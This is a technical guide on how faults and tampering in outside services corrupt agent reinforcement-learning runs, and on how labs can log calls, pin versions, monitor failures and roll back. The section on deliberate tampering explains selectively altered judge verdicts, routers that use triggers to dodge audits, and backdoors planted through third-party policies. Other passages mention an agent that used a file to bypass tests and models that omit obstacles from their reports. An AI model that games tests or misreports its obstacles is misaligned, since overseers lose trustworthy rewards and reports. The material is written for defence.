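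A training run can produce more failures than people can read, so researchers have tried to automate the diagnosis. The usual task is to find the step in a failed attempt's transcript where the decisive error occurred. In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* tested three methods on failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time.

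Later methods score higher, but the results depend heavily on the transcripts. *FALAT* (2026) traces which earlier steps each step depended on. It found the exact step in 46.0 per cent of algorithm-generated transcripts and 29.1 per cent of hand-crafted ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone found it in 38.8 and 18.9 per cent. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 50.0 per cent by filtering out irrelevant steps before a model looked for the error.

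Long transcripts are much harder. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 naturally occurring failures, averaging 156 steps. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, FALAT found the exact step in only 2.8 per cent of them. The best of the five existing methods found it in 13.2 per cent, and the paper's own new method found it in 24.1 per cent.

People find the task difficult too. When two of the benchmark's annotators read the same transcript, they chose the same step 40.3 per cent of the time. Experts settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases, so the final labels are more reliable than the annotators' initial choices. But a failure often has several plausible starting points, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable.

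Attribution looks much easier on artificial errors than on natural failures. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by repeating the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, so the correct answer is known. Duan, Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to find the failing step (*RecordRoute*, November 2026). The table compares its results on 6,257 of those inserted errors with its results on natural failures.

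| Failures | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Duan and colleagues' classifier | 90.9% |
| 218 natural failures | Duan and colleagues' classifier | 27.1% |
| The same 218 failures | Qwen2.5-14B, a language model | 23.9% |
| 1,140 long natural failures | Zhang and colleagues' method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.1% |

Part of the gap comes from transcript length. The transcripts with inserted errors average about 6 steps and the 218 natural ones average 27, so a random guess is more likely to find the error in the shorter ones. The classifier may also have learned to recognise how inserted errors look, since it still found 86.8 per cent of them when the researchers hid the content words. On transcripts from agent software that it had not seen in training, the classifier was right 49.0 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always picks the last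 step.

The table includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But the benchmarks test a different task from the one a training team faces. LongRCA Bench, for instance, left out runs that failed because of infrastructure, so its scores measure how well a method finds the agents' mistakes, not how well it distinguishes a mistake from an outage.

*Verifying the Verifiers* describes a closer match, AutoTriage, in which a model decides whether a failed coding task was the agent's fault or the result of a defect in the task. The best version used GPT-5.2 Codex and could run code and tests in a sandbox. Its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 for agreement between people. Kappa is a statistic that allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Deciding between agent and task seems to be much easier than naming the exact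 step at fault, at least when the defect can still be tested. A sandbox is less useful for investigating a service outage that ended hours ago.

The weaker models in that study attributed failures to the task too often. This kind of error matters because service faults may be rare. Suppose service faults cause 100 of 1,000 failed rollouts. A model that correctly flags 90 per cent of these as service faults, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 900, will flag 180 rollouts, half of them wrongly. If the training code masks every flagged rollout, 90 of the agent's own mistakes will not be penalised.

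Totals taken from transcripts can mislead even when each label is correct. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied attacks on agents and found that 84.9 per cent of the successful ones arrived through a service's response. However, 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the total doesn't show that services are more vulnerable. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between services and local files. Similarly, if 85 per cent of failed rollouts used the search API, the team should check what share of successful ones also did before blaming it.

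### What the agent reports about its own obstacles

Asking the agent what went wrong takes even less effort, but the agent may leave out the fault. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex reduced these omissions substantially. A final answer that mentions no problem is therefore weak evidence that the tools worked, and the team should check the tool logs instead.

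An agent can also report more obstacles when the services haven't changed. During OpenWebRL's training, the share of steps in which the agent discussed a blocker, such as a CAPTCHA or a refused page, rose from 14.2 to 23.7 per cent. The researchers interpret this as a change in how the agent reasons, since it also used more words to summarise its earlier attempts and plan new ones. A team that used these remarks to monitor website access might have concluded that sites were blocking the agent more often. Running the original checkpoint on the same sites would show whether they were.

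## Could someone change the training signal on purpose?

Yes, anyone who controls a service, package or gateway that a training run depends on can change what the run receives. Attackers gained such control more than once in 2026. The accounts of those attacks describe stolen keys and passwords, but none reports an altered reward.

Deliberate tampering is harder to notice than an accident because the attacker chooses which calls to alter. A broken search service usually fails for everyone and leaves errors in the log. An attacker can alter only a few replies, make them look normal, and keep the average reward unchanged.

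Suppose a judge model grades 1,000 coding rollouts and passes half of them. Forty of the rollouts use a particular software library, and 20 of those pass. Somebody who controls the connection to the judge changes the other 20 to passes, and changes 20 passes among the rollouts that don't use the library to failures.

| Rollouts | Number | True pass rate | Recorded pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the library | 40 | 50% | 100% |
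| Don't use it | 960 | 50% | 47.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

The average reward looks normal on a chart, but the updates now strongly favour the library. Outages cause similar selective faults, but here somebody has chosen which behaviour gets rewarded.

The team could look for such changes by regrading a random sample of rollouts over a connection the attacker doesn't control. With 4 per cent of verdicts altered, as here, a sample of 100 has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. If the attacker altered only 0.1 per cent, the team would need about 3,000 rollouts for a 95 per cent chance. Even a judge nobody has tampered with changes some verdicts between gradings, so one disagreement is weak evidence. Several disagreements that have something in common, such as involving the same library, are a better sign of tampering.

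An attacker may be able to corrupt training without touching the rewards. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack on agents that train alongside policies supplied by a third party. The supplied policy interacts with the environment only in legitimate ways, and the attacker has no access to the victim's weights or rewards. Corrupting 3 per cent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and the attack's success rate peaked above 90 per cent. A tool result could in principle plant a backdoor in a search agent too, because what the agent reads affects the actions that the training update then reinforces.

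### Changed content at an unchanged address

The best-studied case of tampering through outside content involves image datasets. Many of these are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be expensive and copyright may forbid it. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) how an attacker could use this delay to give later users different images. They call this attack split-view poisoning.

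When an owner stops paying for a domain name, whoever buys it next controls every image address on it. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets. They bought some lapsed domains, answered every image request with a "not found" error, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. In a test on a local copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

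The researchers looked for real attacks of this kind and found none. In one dataset, a single domain had changed both owner and images, but the new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. Ordinary changes were far more common. By August 2022, 183 million of LAION-400M's roughly 408 million images had changed since the dataset's release in 2021. A few malicious changes would be hard to find among so many harmless ones.

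Agents that read live pages have the same weakness. If the tram operator in the earlier example let its domain lapse, whoever bought it next could publish any passenger figures they liked, and the page would load without an error.

A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, can detect such a swap. The dataset's maintainers publish each image's hash along with its address. The user's software computes the hash again after the download and discards the image if the two hashes differ. Carlini and colleagues recommend the SHA-256 standard, for which nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Six datasets added hashes after the researchers' warning.

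The check also rejects harmless changes, since resizing or recompressing a picture gives it a new hash. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Enforcing the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million images still online. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a harmful image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

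Hashes therefore suit files that should never change, such as a package, a set of tests or a model's weights. They are little use for checking live search results, which are supposed to change. A new page or a different order changes the hash, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. A hash of a saved search result can still show later that nobody has edited the saved copy.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the content was sound to begin with. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles and copies them in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit an article just before its turn. Volunteers may remove the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it, and the snapshot's hash will still match. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, assuming no obstacles such as a blocked account. An offline training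 environment built from a Wikipedia snapshot, like the Tongyi team's, could preserve such an edit for the whole run. Waiting before including new edits in a snapshot helps, because editors remove about half of the edits they eventually reject within five minutes of posting, and about 90 per cent within a day.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface. Developers can use it as a library or run it as a gateway, a server that forwards their requests to the providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python package registry. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a server that the company behind LiteLLM did not control.

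Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the attack started with Trivy, a security tool LiteLLM used to scan its own code without fixing which version to use. A compromised version of Trivy ran in the same environment as the release process, where it could read the long-lived passwords for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. The attackers then apparently uploaded their packages to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's release process.

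Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360, a security company, says PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, three hours after the release. It also says another company, FutureSearch, discovered the malware at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) added the second malicious version to its warning at 12:30. LiteLLM tells users to check anything installed up to 16:00, and a team going through old training logs should use that longer window.

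FutureSearch noticed the malware because a bug made it launch copies of itself until the machine crashed. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for much longer.

One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. A hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. TechRepublic reports in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* that Meta paused its projects with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether training data had been exposed. Neither account mentions altered data.

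Besides stealing, the attackers could probably have changed a judge's verdicts, because both malicious versions had code in the gateway's server program, which handles requests and replies in readable form. The lack of reports of such tampering is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, since someone who alters verdicts has good reason to keep quiet, unlike thieves, who often reveal themselves by demanding a ransom.

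A similar attack in May 2026 compromised the packages that Mistral, a French AI company, provides for calling its models. Mistral (2026) reports that one version of its Python package collected credentials as soon as a program imported it. That version stayed on PyPI for about three hours. A team that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided both attacks. Dholakia and Jaff plan to introduce a waiting period for LiteLLM's own dependencies.

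### Dishonest intermediaries

Sometimes the operator of the gateway is the attacker. Encryption normally protects a request all the way from the customer to the provider. But a router, which passes requests on to several providers, has to decrypt each request and open a new connection, so its operator can read and change everything that passes through it.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine of the 428 inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency with a planted key. These were cheap or free services from informal sources, so the results are weak evidence about established companies. The attacks targeted users' computers and secrets rather than rewards, but changing a judge's verdict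 would require only the same access.

Two of the routers used triggers to avoid detection. Xie, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) that a router can wait for a certain keyword, tool or number of requests before it changes anything. An auditor who sends a limited set of test prompts may then see only unaltered replies. The statistical audits described earlier have the same weakness.

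Screening the replies for anything suspicious catches only some tampering. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu, Shou and colleagues tested screening that flagged 89 per cent of plain code injections but only about half of the evasive ones. It would probably do worse on verdicts, because a false "pass" looks exactly like a real one. It would be better for the provider to sign each reply so that customers could check whether anyone had changed it, but the researchers found no major provider that did this.

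Unofficial resellers are also hard to hold accountable. Of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 belong to individuals who don't clearly disclose who they are. If a reseller substitutes a different judge model, the rewards change whether or not the reseller meant to deceive anyone.

Stolen keys can also cause faults that look accidental. In another of the experiments by Liu, Shou and colleagues, outsiders used a leaked OpenAI key to generate 100 million tokens. If this happened to a lab's key, the thief could use up the lab's quota or spending cap, and the lab's judge calls would start to fail with the same error code as an ordinary rate limit.

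### What signatures and attestation prove

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. Several systems use signatures to secure software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for build provenance, a signed record of which build system produced a package and from what source code. With in-toto, a project lists the steps a release requires and who may perform them, and whoever performs a step signs a record of it. Sigstore ties signatures to an identity, such as an email account or an automated build process, and enters them in a public log. Developers can use it to sign all the files of a model together.

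Hardware attestation lets a customer check which program is running on somebody else's machine. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't read or modify. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the customer can trace to the manufacturer. The customer then compares this hash with the expected one.

| Method | What it proves | What it can miss |
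|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as when somebody computed the hash | The file was already harmful |
| SLSA provenance | Which system built the package, and from what source | An attacker was inside the build system |
| in-toto | The authorised parties signed off each required step | One of those parties was compromised |
| Sigstore model signing | Who signed the weights, and that they are unaltered | A remote service runs different weights |
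| Hardware attestation | Which program a remote machine is running | The program itself is harmful or faulty |

An attack on TanStack, a set of libraries for building websites, shows the limits of provenance. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. According to Patch Day Alert, a security blog, all of them had valid SLSA provenance and Sigstore signatures because the attacker's code ran inside TanStack's real build process. The provenance correctly recorded where the build took place. Provenance would have worked better against the LiteLLM attackers, who bypassed the official process. If LiteLLM had issued it for every release, users who required it would have rejected the malicious versions.

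Since the March attack, LiteLLM has used Cosign, a Sigstore tool, to sign its Docker images, which are ready-made packages of the gateway and everything it needs to run. Signing them is a sensible precaution, but the attack came through PyPI and didn't affect users of the official Docker image. For the PyPI packages, the company has published hashes of the versions it checked and has begun replacing its long-lived publishing passwords with temporary credentials.

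None of the signing methods can show that a remote judge behaves as it did last month. A developer who calls the judge through an API never receives its weights, so has no file to check. Attestation could detect a change if the attested hash covered the weights, the serving software and any hidden instructions. But Xie and colleagues write that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", so somebody still has to inspect the code and confirm that it produces the expected hash.

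### The costs and limits of attestation

Cai and colleagues served Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without this kind of hardware protection to measure the overhead it adds.

| Effect of the protection | One request at a time | 64 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 9% longer | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 15% fewer | 3% fewer |

A training run sends its judge many requests at once, so the right-hand column is more relevant, and the 3 per cent loss of throughput there is small. But the test used a small model on a single processor, and a large judge spread over several might lose more. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main obstacle. Providers would need suitable hardware, software that outsiders can verify, and a way to publish hashes of their models. Customers would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

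Xie and colleagues built an attested router that needs no help from the provider. Only 851 lines of its code handle readable requests, and those run in an enclave that the customer's software checks before sending anything. The router blocked all four kinds of attack that succeeded against an ordinary router. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request, which could be a judge prompt with several screenshots. If all 43,200 judge calls in a typical *OpenWebRL* run were that large, the router would add 2.2 hours of waiting in total, spread over many parallel rollouts.

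The router protects only the connection to the model. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, and they do not consider physical attacks on the processor or attacks that infer its secrets from side effects such as timing. The operator can still see the size and timing of each request and can make requests fail. If the training code scores a missing verdict as zero, an operator who blocked only long requests could push the policy towards shorter answers. But the team could see in the log that the failed requests were unusually long.

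## What should a lab record, pin and check?

A lab should record every call that a run makes to an outside service, pin every version it can, and test the services before, during and after the run. Without this evidence, a lab can lose a lot of GPU time. Yan and colleagues describe 41 incidents at Amazon and put an upper limit on the GPU time lost in ten of them. Those limits total 7,818 GPU-hours, including 3,721 for four incidents whose cause the team never established.

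Some parts of the practice in the table have worked in real systems. The others are proposals, and their thresholds are only starting points.

| Part of the practice | Fault it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A record of every tool and grader call | A service that changes without an error | Proposal; existing logs cover parts of it |
| Software images pinned by digest | An image that changes under the same name | Tested at Amazon |
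| A reference solution must pass and an empty one fail | A grader that rejects good work or accepts anything | Tested at Amazon |
| A probe of each sandbox's settings | A memory limit or network rule that differs from the plan | Tested at Amazon |
| Failure limits for each tool and task | An outage, or a website that blocks the agent | Proposal |
| Rules for pausing and rolling back | Faulty rewards that keep reaching the weights | Proposal |
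| Regrading stored rollouts | A judge that becomes stricter or more lenient | Tested at Amazon for coding tasks |
| Repeated validation of benchmark tasks | Version drift | Tested on Terminal-Bench |

### A record of every call

Suppose the tram agent searches for the 2024 passenger figure, but a fault makes the search service return an empty list. The agent guesses that passenger numbers grew by about 10 per cent, and the judge rejects the answer. The table uses invented entries and a proposed format to show the records a lab might keep of the search and the grading.

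| Field | Tool call | Grader call |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout, group and task | 21817, 2728, tram growth | 21817, 2728, tram growth |
| Policy checkpoint | 60 | 60 |
| Time sent (UTC) | 14:07:31 | 14:09:02 |
| Version requested | Search API, version 2 | Judge snapshot of 1 May |
| Version returned | None given | Judge snapshot of 1 May |
| Request | "tram passengers 2024" | Grader prompt 7, the agent's answer and the reference answer |
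| Response | An empty list, and its hash | The raw verdict, "Too low. FAIL", and its hash |
| Status | 200 (success) | 200 (success) |
| Retries | 1, after a timeout | 0 |
| Source | Live, main provider | Live, main provider |
| Latency | 11.2 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Score | None | 0 |
| Final treatment of the rollout | Used in update 61 | Used in update 61 |

The two version fields would show when an alias starts pointing to a new model, as long as the API returns the name of the model it used. They can't reveal a change behind a fixed name. To detect such a change, the lab needs to resend the stored request and compare the replies.

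Saving the judge's raw verdicts helps if the judge's wording changes and the parser starts to record zeros. The lab can then fix the parser and recalculate the scores without calling the judge again.

If a response came from a cache, the record should also include the original request and when it was made. In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with stored tool responses instead of live calls. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 46.3 per cent, compared with 48.7 per cent after training with live tools. When a query wasn't in the store, the system returned the response to the most similar stored query if the similarity score was above 0.75. A search for 2024 passenger numbers could therefore return the results for 2019, and a reader could detect the mismatch only if the record contained both queries.

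The record should describe what happened rather than what the lab configured. In one check at Amazon, six sandboxes were labeled as having no internet access, but all six could reach the internet because the software that created them had never installed the block.

A lab should also record complete error messages. During Amazon's campaign C, the warnings included only the first line of each error, so Yan and colleagues could count 39,834 failures with the same general server error but had to infer the cause from a sample of full error traces.

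### Tracing a two-hour fault

Suppose a run of 54,000 rollouts takes 75 hours and makes 150 updates, each from 45 groups of eight rollouts. Between 14:00 and 16:00 one day, the search service answers most queries with an empty list and a success code. The error rate stays normal, but the empty lists all have the same hash. An investigator can plot how often that hash occurs to see when the fault began and ended.

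The investigator then follows the records from the calls to the updates:

| Search of the records | Illustrative result |
|---|---|
| Searches that returned an empty list between 14:00 and 16:00 | 6,000 calls |
| Later searches that got one of those lists from the cache | 900 calls |
| Rollouts that made any of these calls | 1,500 rollouts |
| Those rollouts that the training code scored and did not mask | 1,380 rollouts |
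| Groups that contain the scored rollouts | 210 groups |
| Updates that used these groups | Updates 61 to 66, and 79 |

Four updates took place during the two-hour fault. Updates 65 and 66 used rollouts that had begun during the fault and finished after it. Update 79 came hours later, but some of its rollouts received empty lists that the cache had saved as successful searches. Someone who had only the reward curve and the time of the fault would probably suspect just the four updates that took place during it.

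The fault also affected rollouts that received no faulty response. The 210 groups contain 1,680 rollouts. If all 120 masked rollouts are among them, 180 remain whose searches worked but whose advantages the training code calculated by comparison with affected rollouts. Every checkpoint from update 61 onwards inherits the changes, even if its own rollouts were sound.

These counts identify where the fault could have done harm but don't measure the harm. Some of the empty lists were probably correct, and some agents would have found the answer with another search. To estimate the damage, the lab could run checkpoint 60 again on the affected tasks with the service working and compare the rewards.

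### Before the run

Yan and colleagues pinned software images by digest, a hash that identifies one exact image, in all their campaigns so that the agent's sandbox and the grading sandbox would match. They used digests because a tag such as "latest" can later point to a different image. But pinning an image doesn't keep it available. In an earlier project, the registry deleted a base image after its retention period, and the team could no longer create sandboxes. The team rebuilt the image, pinned it by digest and extended the retention period. A lab should keep its own copies of images and packages, and store the grader's prompt and parsing code with them.

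In its check, the Amazon team grades the reference and empty patches twice each, in fresh sandboxes. Two runs will catch a completely broken test but may miss an unreliable one. A test that wrongly rejects good work 10 per cent of the time still has an 81 per cent chance of accepting it twice in a row.

The check needs a third outcome, "no verdict", besides pass and fail. In one pool of 280 tasks, nine gave no verdict because the sandboxes had only 120 seconds to start, including the time to download the image. A lab that counted these tasks as defective would have removed them because of a slow download. Removing tasks also changes the training data, so the lab should record which ones it removed and why.

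Grading a stored patch doesn't test whether the system can extract an agent's changes from its sandbox. Yan and colleagues tested the whole process in a short training run with 640 gradings. In 165 of them, the grader had to undo edits that came with the task's image before it could apply the agent's patch. Patches that can't be applied score zero, so without this step the system could have given zeros to correct work on those tasks.

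A separate program inside the sandbox compares eight settings, including the memory limit, time zone and network access, with the plan. When the researchers deliberately declared the wrong time limit and another wrong setting for 240 sandboxes, the program rejected all of them. In stored readings from other runs, it had found 116 cases in which the declared and actual memory limits differed, with one at 16 gigabytes and the other at 8. The team's tests on SWE-Gym showed that a mismatch like this can change a reward.

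A lab can't look inside a rented judge or search engine, but it can test both before the run. The judge should pass each reference answer and fail a blank one, and a few fixed searches should return the pages that the tasks need. These tests would catch an incorrect parser or an exhausted account, but not a judge that is slightly too strict.

### During the run

A single limit on the overall failure rate can miss a tool that fails completely but handles only a few of the calls. The lab should set a separate limit for each tool and task, and base each limit on the number of calls.

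Suppose each group makes 40 searches and 1 per cent of searches normally fail, independently of one another. An update with 1,800 searches then has about 18 failures, so a limit of 3 per cent for the search tool, or 54 failures, would almost never raise a false alarm. The same limit would be far too strict for a single task, because two failures in 40 searches are already 5 per cent.

For a single task, an alarm set at three failures would go off by chance about once every three updates, and one set at five about once in three complete runs. If a website blocks the agent, nearly all the calls for its task will fail, so the higher limit would still catch the problem. Real failures tend to come in bursts, which cause more false alarms than this calculation suggests. A lab should test its limits on logs from earlier runs before letting them stop a new run.

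Limits on errors would not have caught the empty lists, so the lab should also track the share of empty results, unreadable verdicts, failed first attempts, and calls that go to the cache or a backup provider. A sudden shift in any of these is a reason to look at the responses, even if the average reward hasn't changed.

More sensitive rules catch more faults but also stop more healthy services. Yan and colleagues applied one rule to the records of 69,812 gradings. It removed a reusable sandbox if the sandbox gave no verdict or contradicted an earlier verdict for the same patch and tests. The rule caught two of three faulty sandboxes early but also removed three healthy ones after unreliable tests. A stricter version removed 135 healthy sandboxes.

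When failures exceed the limit, the lab should withhold the affected rollouts from the next update, and stop starting new ones if the fault continues. It should save the evidence before any automatic cleanup. At Amazon, one faulty sandbox gave four wrong zeros, but the system had deleted the sandbox before the team investigated. In another incident, a timeout ended ten training runs that had stalled for 100 minutes, and nobody established why they stalled.

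Automatic stopping rules can work in practice. Yan and colleagues ended one experiment after two of its twelve planned tests because a rule about failures in other jobs on the cluster required it. However, that rule protected other users' work rather than the reward.

Rolling back means returning to a checkpoint from before the fault and retraining from there. In the example, the last clean checkpoint is 60, so if the lab notices the fault after update 66, it loses six updates, or three hours of training. If it notices after update 79, it loses nineteen updates, or nine and a half hours. Leaving out the affected rollouts from then on wouldn't be equivalent to rolling back, because the altered policy has already generated all the later ones.

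A sensible rule might be to roll back without further tests when this would lose less than, say, half a day of training. For longer losses, the lab could first compare checkpoint 60 with the current policy on the same tasks, using working services. The comparison should include the behaviour the fault would have discouraged, which in this example is searching. If the current policy still searches as often as checkpoint 60 and scores at least as well, rolling back would probably waste good training.

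A rollback has to restore the weights, the optimiser's internal state, the task queue and the state of the random number generators. The lab should also remove the faulty responses from the cache, or the new run will read the same empty lists again.

### After the run

A lab should regrade a sample of rollouts from throughout the run with one fixed grader. If scores rise less over the run under that grader than they did in the original rewards, part of the apparent improvement came from a change in the original grader. The sample should include both passes and failures, since a grader can become more lenient in some cases and stricter in others.

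The stored rollouts must also be easy to search. Yan and colleagues looked for patches containing a type of file that an earlier agent had used to bypass tests. They found ten rewarded patches with such a file, none of which had changed a verdict. But they searched only 56 of the 122 training runs, because they had not retrieved the other 66 from long-term storage.

For an evaluation, the lab should publish how many tasks passed, failed and aborted, and why the aborted ones did so. With "60 passed, 30 failed, 10 aborted", readers can calculate the success rate whether aborted tasks are excluded or counted as failures. Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, has one command that excludes samples from a finished evaluation's results and another that scores them as empty attempts (*inspect log*). A team should report which command it used.

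### Repeated validation of a benchmark

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have two checks for finding defects that appear after a release. In the first, an AI agent reviews the task's instructions and the logs of past attempts. The second rebuilds the task's environment and runs the reference solution. Maintainers can start the checks by hand or have them run automatically when somebody proposes a change to a task. The agent can also draft a repair and revise it up to five times, but only a human maintainer can accept it.

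The AI review works best as a first filter. Buchanan and colleagues compared its results with the 28 tasks they eventually repaired. It had flagged 20 of those tasks (71.4 per cent), and 20 of its 35 flags (57.1 per cent) were correct. The review had helped to decide which tasks to repair, so an independent test might give lower figures.

Cheaper AI reviewers were especially inconsistent about drift, agreeing with one another at a kappa of only 0.21 to 0.41. The maintainers instead rely on running the reference solution, which tests more directly whether a package or website still works.

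Running that test only when somebody proposes a change can miss drift, which happens when nobody touches the task. A lab could also run the reference solutions on a schedule, for example every week and just before each important evaluation. It should run an empty solution at the same time, in case drift has made the tests too lenient.

Buchanan and colleagues also raised time and memory limits that were too tight, so that the reference solution and the tests have at least 1.5 times what they need. The extra time leaves some room for a slow download. They argue that each release of a benchmark should have its own version number, a digest for every task and a public list of changes, so that a lab could see which tasks it needs to run again.

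### What existing tools record

Some companies let customers train models on their own tasks, using graders that run on the companies' servers. OpenAI's *Alpha*, the reference page for its fine-tuning graders, lists 14 error fields for each result, including separate ones for a server error at the judge model, a refusal by the judge, a verdict that the service couldn't parse, and a crash in the customer's grading code. This is much more useful than a score of zero alone. But the result has no named field for the time of the call, a request ID, the number of retries or the raw verdict. A customer would have to record these separately to trace a fault that lasted two hours.

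The service is about to close. *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a company email saying that existing customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. A team that wants to keep its grading history should export it before losing access.

Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* advises customers to write grading code that handles every possible error and always returns a number. This keeps a run going, but if the code returns 0 after an error, the error looks like a wrong answer, so the lab needs to store the error alongside the number. Microsoft's Python graders have no network access, so an outage at another company can't affect them.

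According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, Inspect's log format includes software package versions, the model API's address, errors followed by a retry, any switch to a fallback model, and the number of samples without a score. If someone changes a setting during the evaluation or marks a sample as invalid, the log can show who did it, when and why.

Some of Inspect's defaults affect failure attribution. Inspect keeps the raw request and reply for every API error, but only for the first few successful calls to each model. The log still contains the conversation and the scores, but a team that wants to compare every raw reply must turn on full logging. Inspect also stops an evaluation at the first sample error, unless the user allows a certain number or share of samples to fail. That limit applies to the whole evaluation, so a team that wants a limit for each tool would have to add its own.

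Inspect can limit an agent's working time instead of its wall-clock time. Working time excludes waits for retries and rate limits but includes slow tool calls, so a search service that takes a minute to reply can use up the agent's time. Inspect's log format is for evaluations, so a training team would need to add each rollout's group, its policy checkpoint and the update that used it.

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe AI models and datasets. Comparing the lists from two runs would reveal a new package version or a different dataset. A bill of materials can include a remote judge as a service the program uses, but it doesn't record individual calls, so it can't show which weights produced the response to a particular call or what that response was.

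### Storage

Keeping full responses is affordable for most text-based runs. If each of the 54,000 rollouts makes 10 calls and each call stores 20 kB, the total is

54,000 × 10 × 20 kB = 10.8 GB

Storing this for a year would cost about $2.60, at an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Peng and colleagues' training run was similar in size, with 51,200 rollouts of up to six steps.

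Logging every model request in full can make the files much larger, because an agent usually resends all its earlier tool results at every step. In a rollout with ten tool results, the log would contain the first result ten times, the second nine times, and so on. At 20 kB per result, those 55 copies add up to 59 GB over the run. The lab can avoid this by storing each result once and referring to it by its hash. UK AISI's *eval logs* describes a similar fix in Inspect, which now removes repeated messages from its logs.

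Images take up more space. In a typical run, *OpenWebRL* makes 43,200 calls to its judge with three screenshots each, which would need 26 GB at an assumed 200 kB per screenshot. Storing them still costs little compared with the run itself, but a lab with hundreds of runs may want to keep complete records for a few months and only a sample after that.

### Privacy and licences

Search results and web pages can contain people's names, addresses and posts, and requests can contain passwords or API keys. A lab should remove credentials before it stores a request, restrict who can read the records, and set a date for deleting the full text. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation limits how long organisations may keep personal data, and in some cases lets people demand its deletion.

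After deleting a response, the lab can keep its hash, size, status and time. These details are enough to find the affected updates, but not to regrade the rollout or see what the agent read. A hash can reveal short, predictable data. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match. A keyed hash, which includes a secret key in the calculation, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

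A service's terms may limit how long a customer can store its responses and whether the customer can train on them or share them. A lab may need separate permission to store responses for a private investigation, replay them in training and publish them. If it can't store the text, it can still keep the text's hash and the page addresses, or it can run that part of the training on material it has the right to keep.

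### What to ask of vendors

A lab has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract. It should ask for:

- a version identifier and a request ID in every response
- notice of changes that could affect results, including changes behind a fixed model name
- a retirement date later than the planned end of the run, with time to compare the old and new versions
- the start and end of each incident, and a way to look up which requests it affected
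- written permission to store responses for investigations.

Only the provider knows which requests went to a faulty server. If it gave the lab a list of those request IDs, the lab could trace the affected rollouts directly. Smaller customers may not be able to negotiate for such a list, but they can compare vendors' published policies and keep a second service ready.

Notice periods vary, even within one company. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Evals dashboard, API and graders on 30 November, 180 days later. The email in *Deprecation notice* gave 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for two dated search models, so a lab that had pinned its search tool to one of them would have needed a replacement. The shutdown date matters more than the length of the notice, because a judge can be shut down before a long run ends even if the vendor announced it early.

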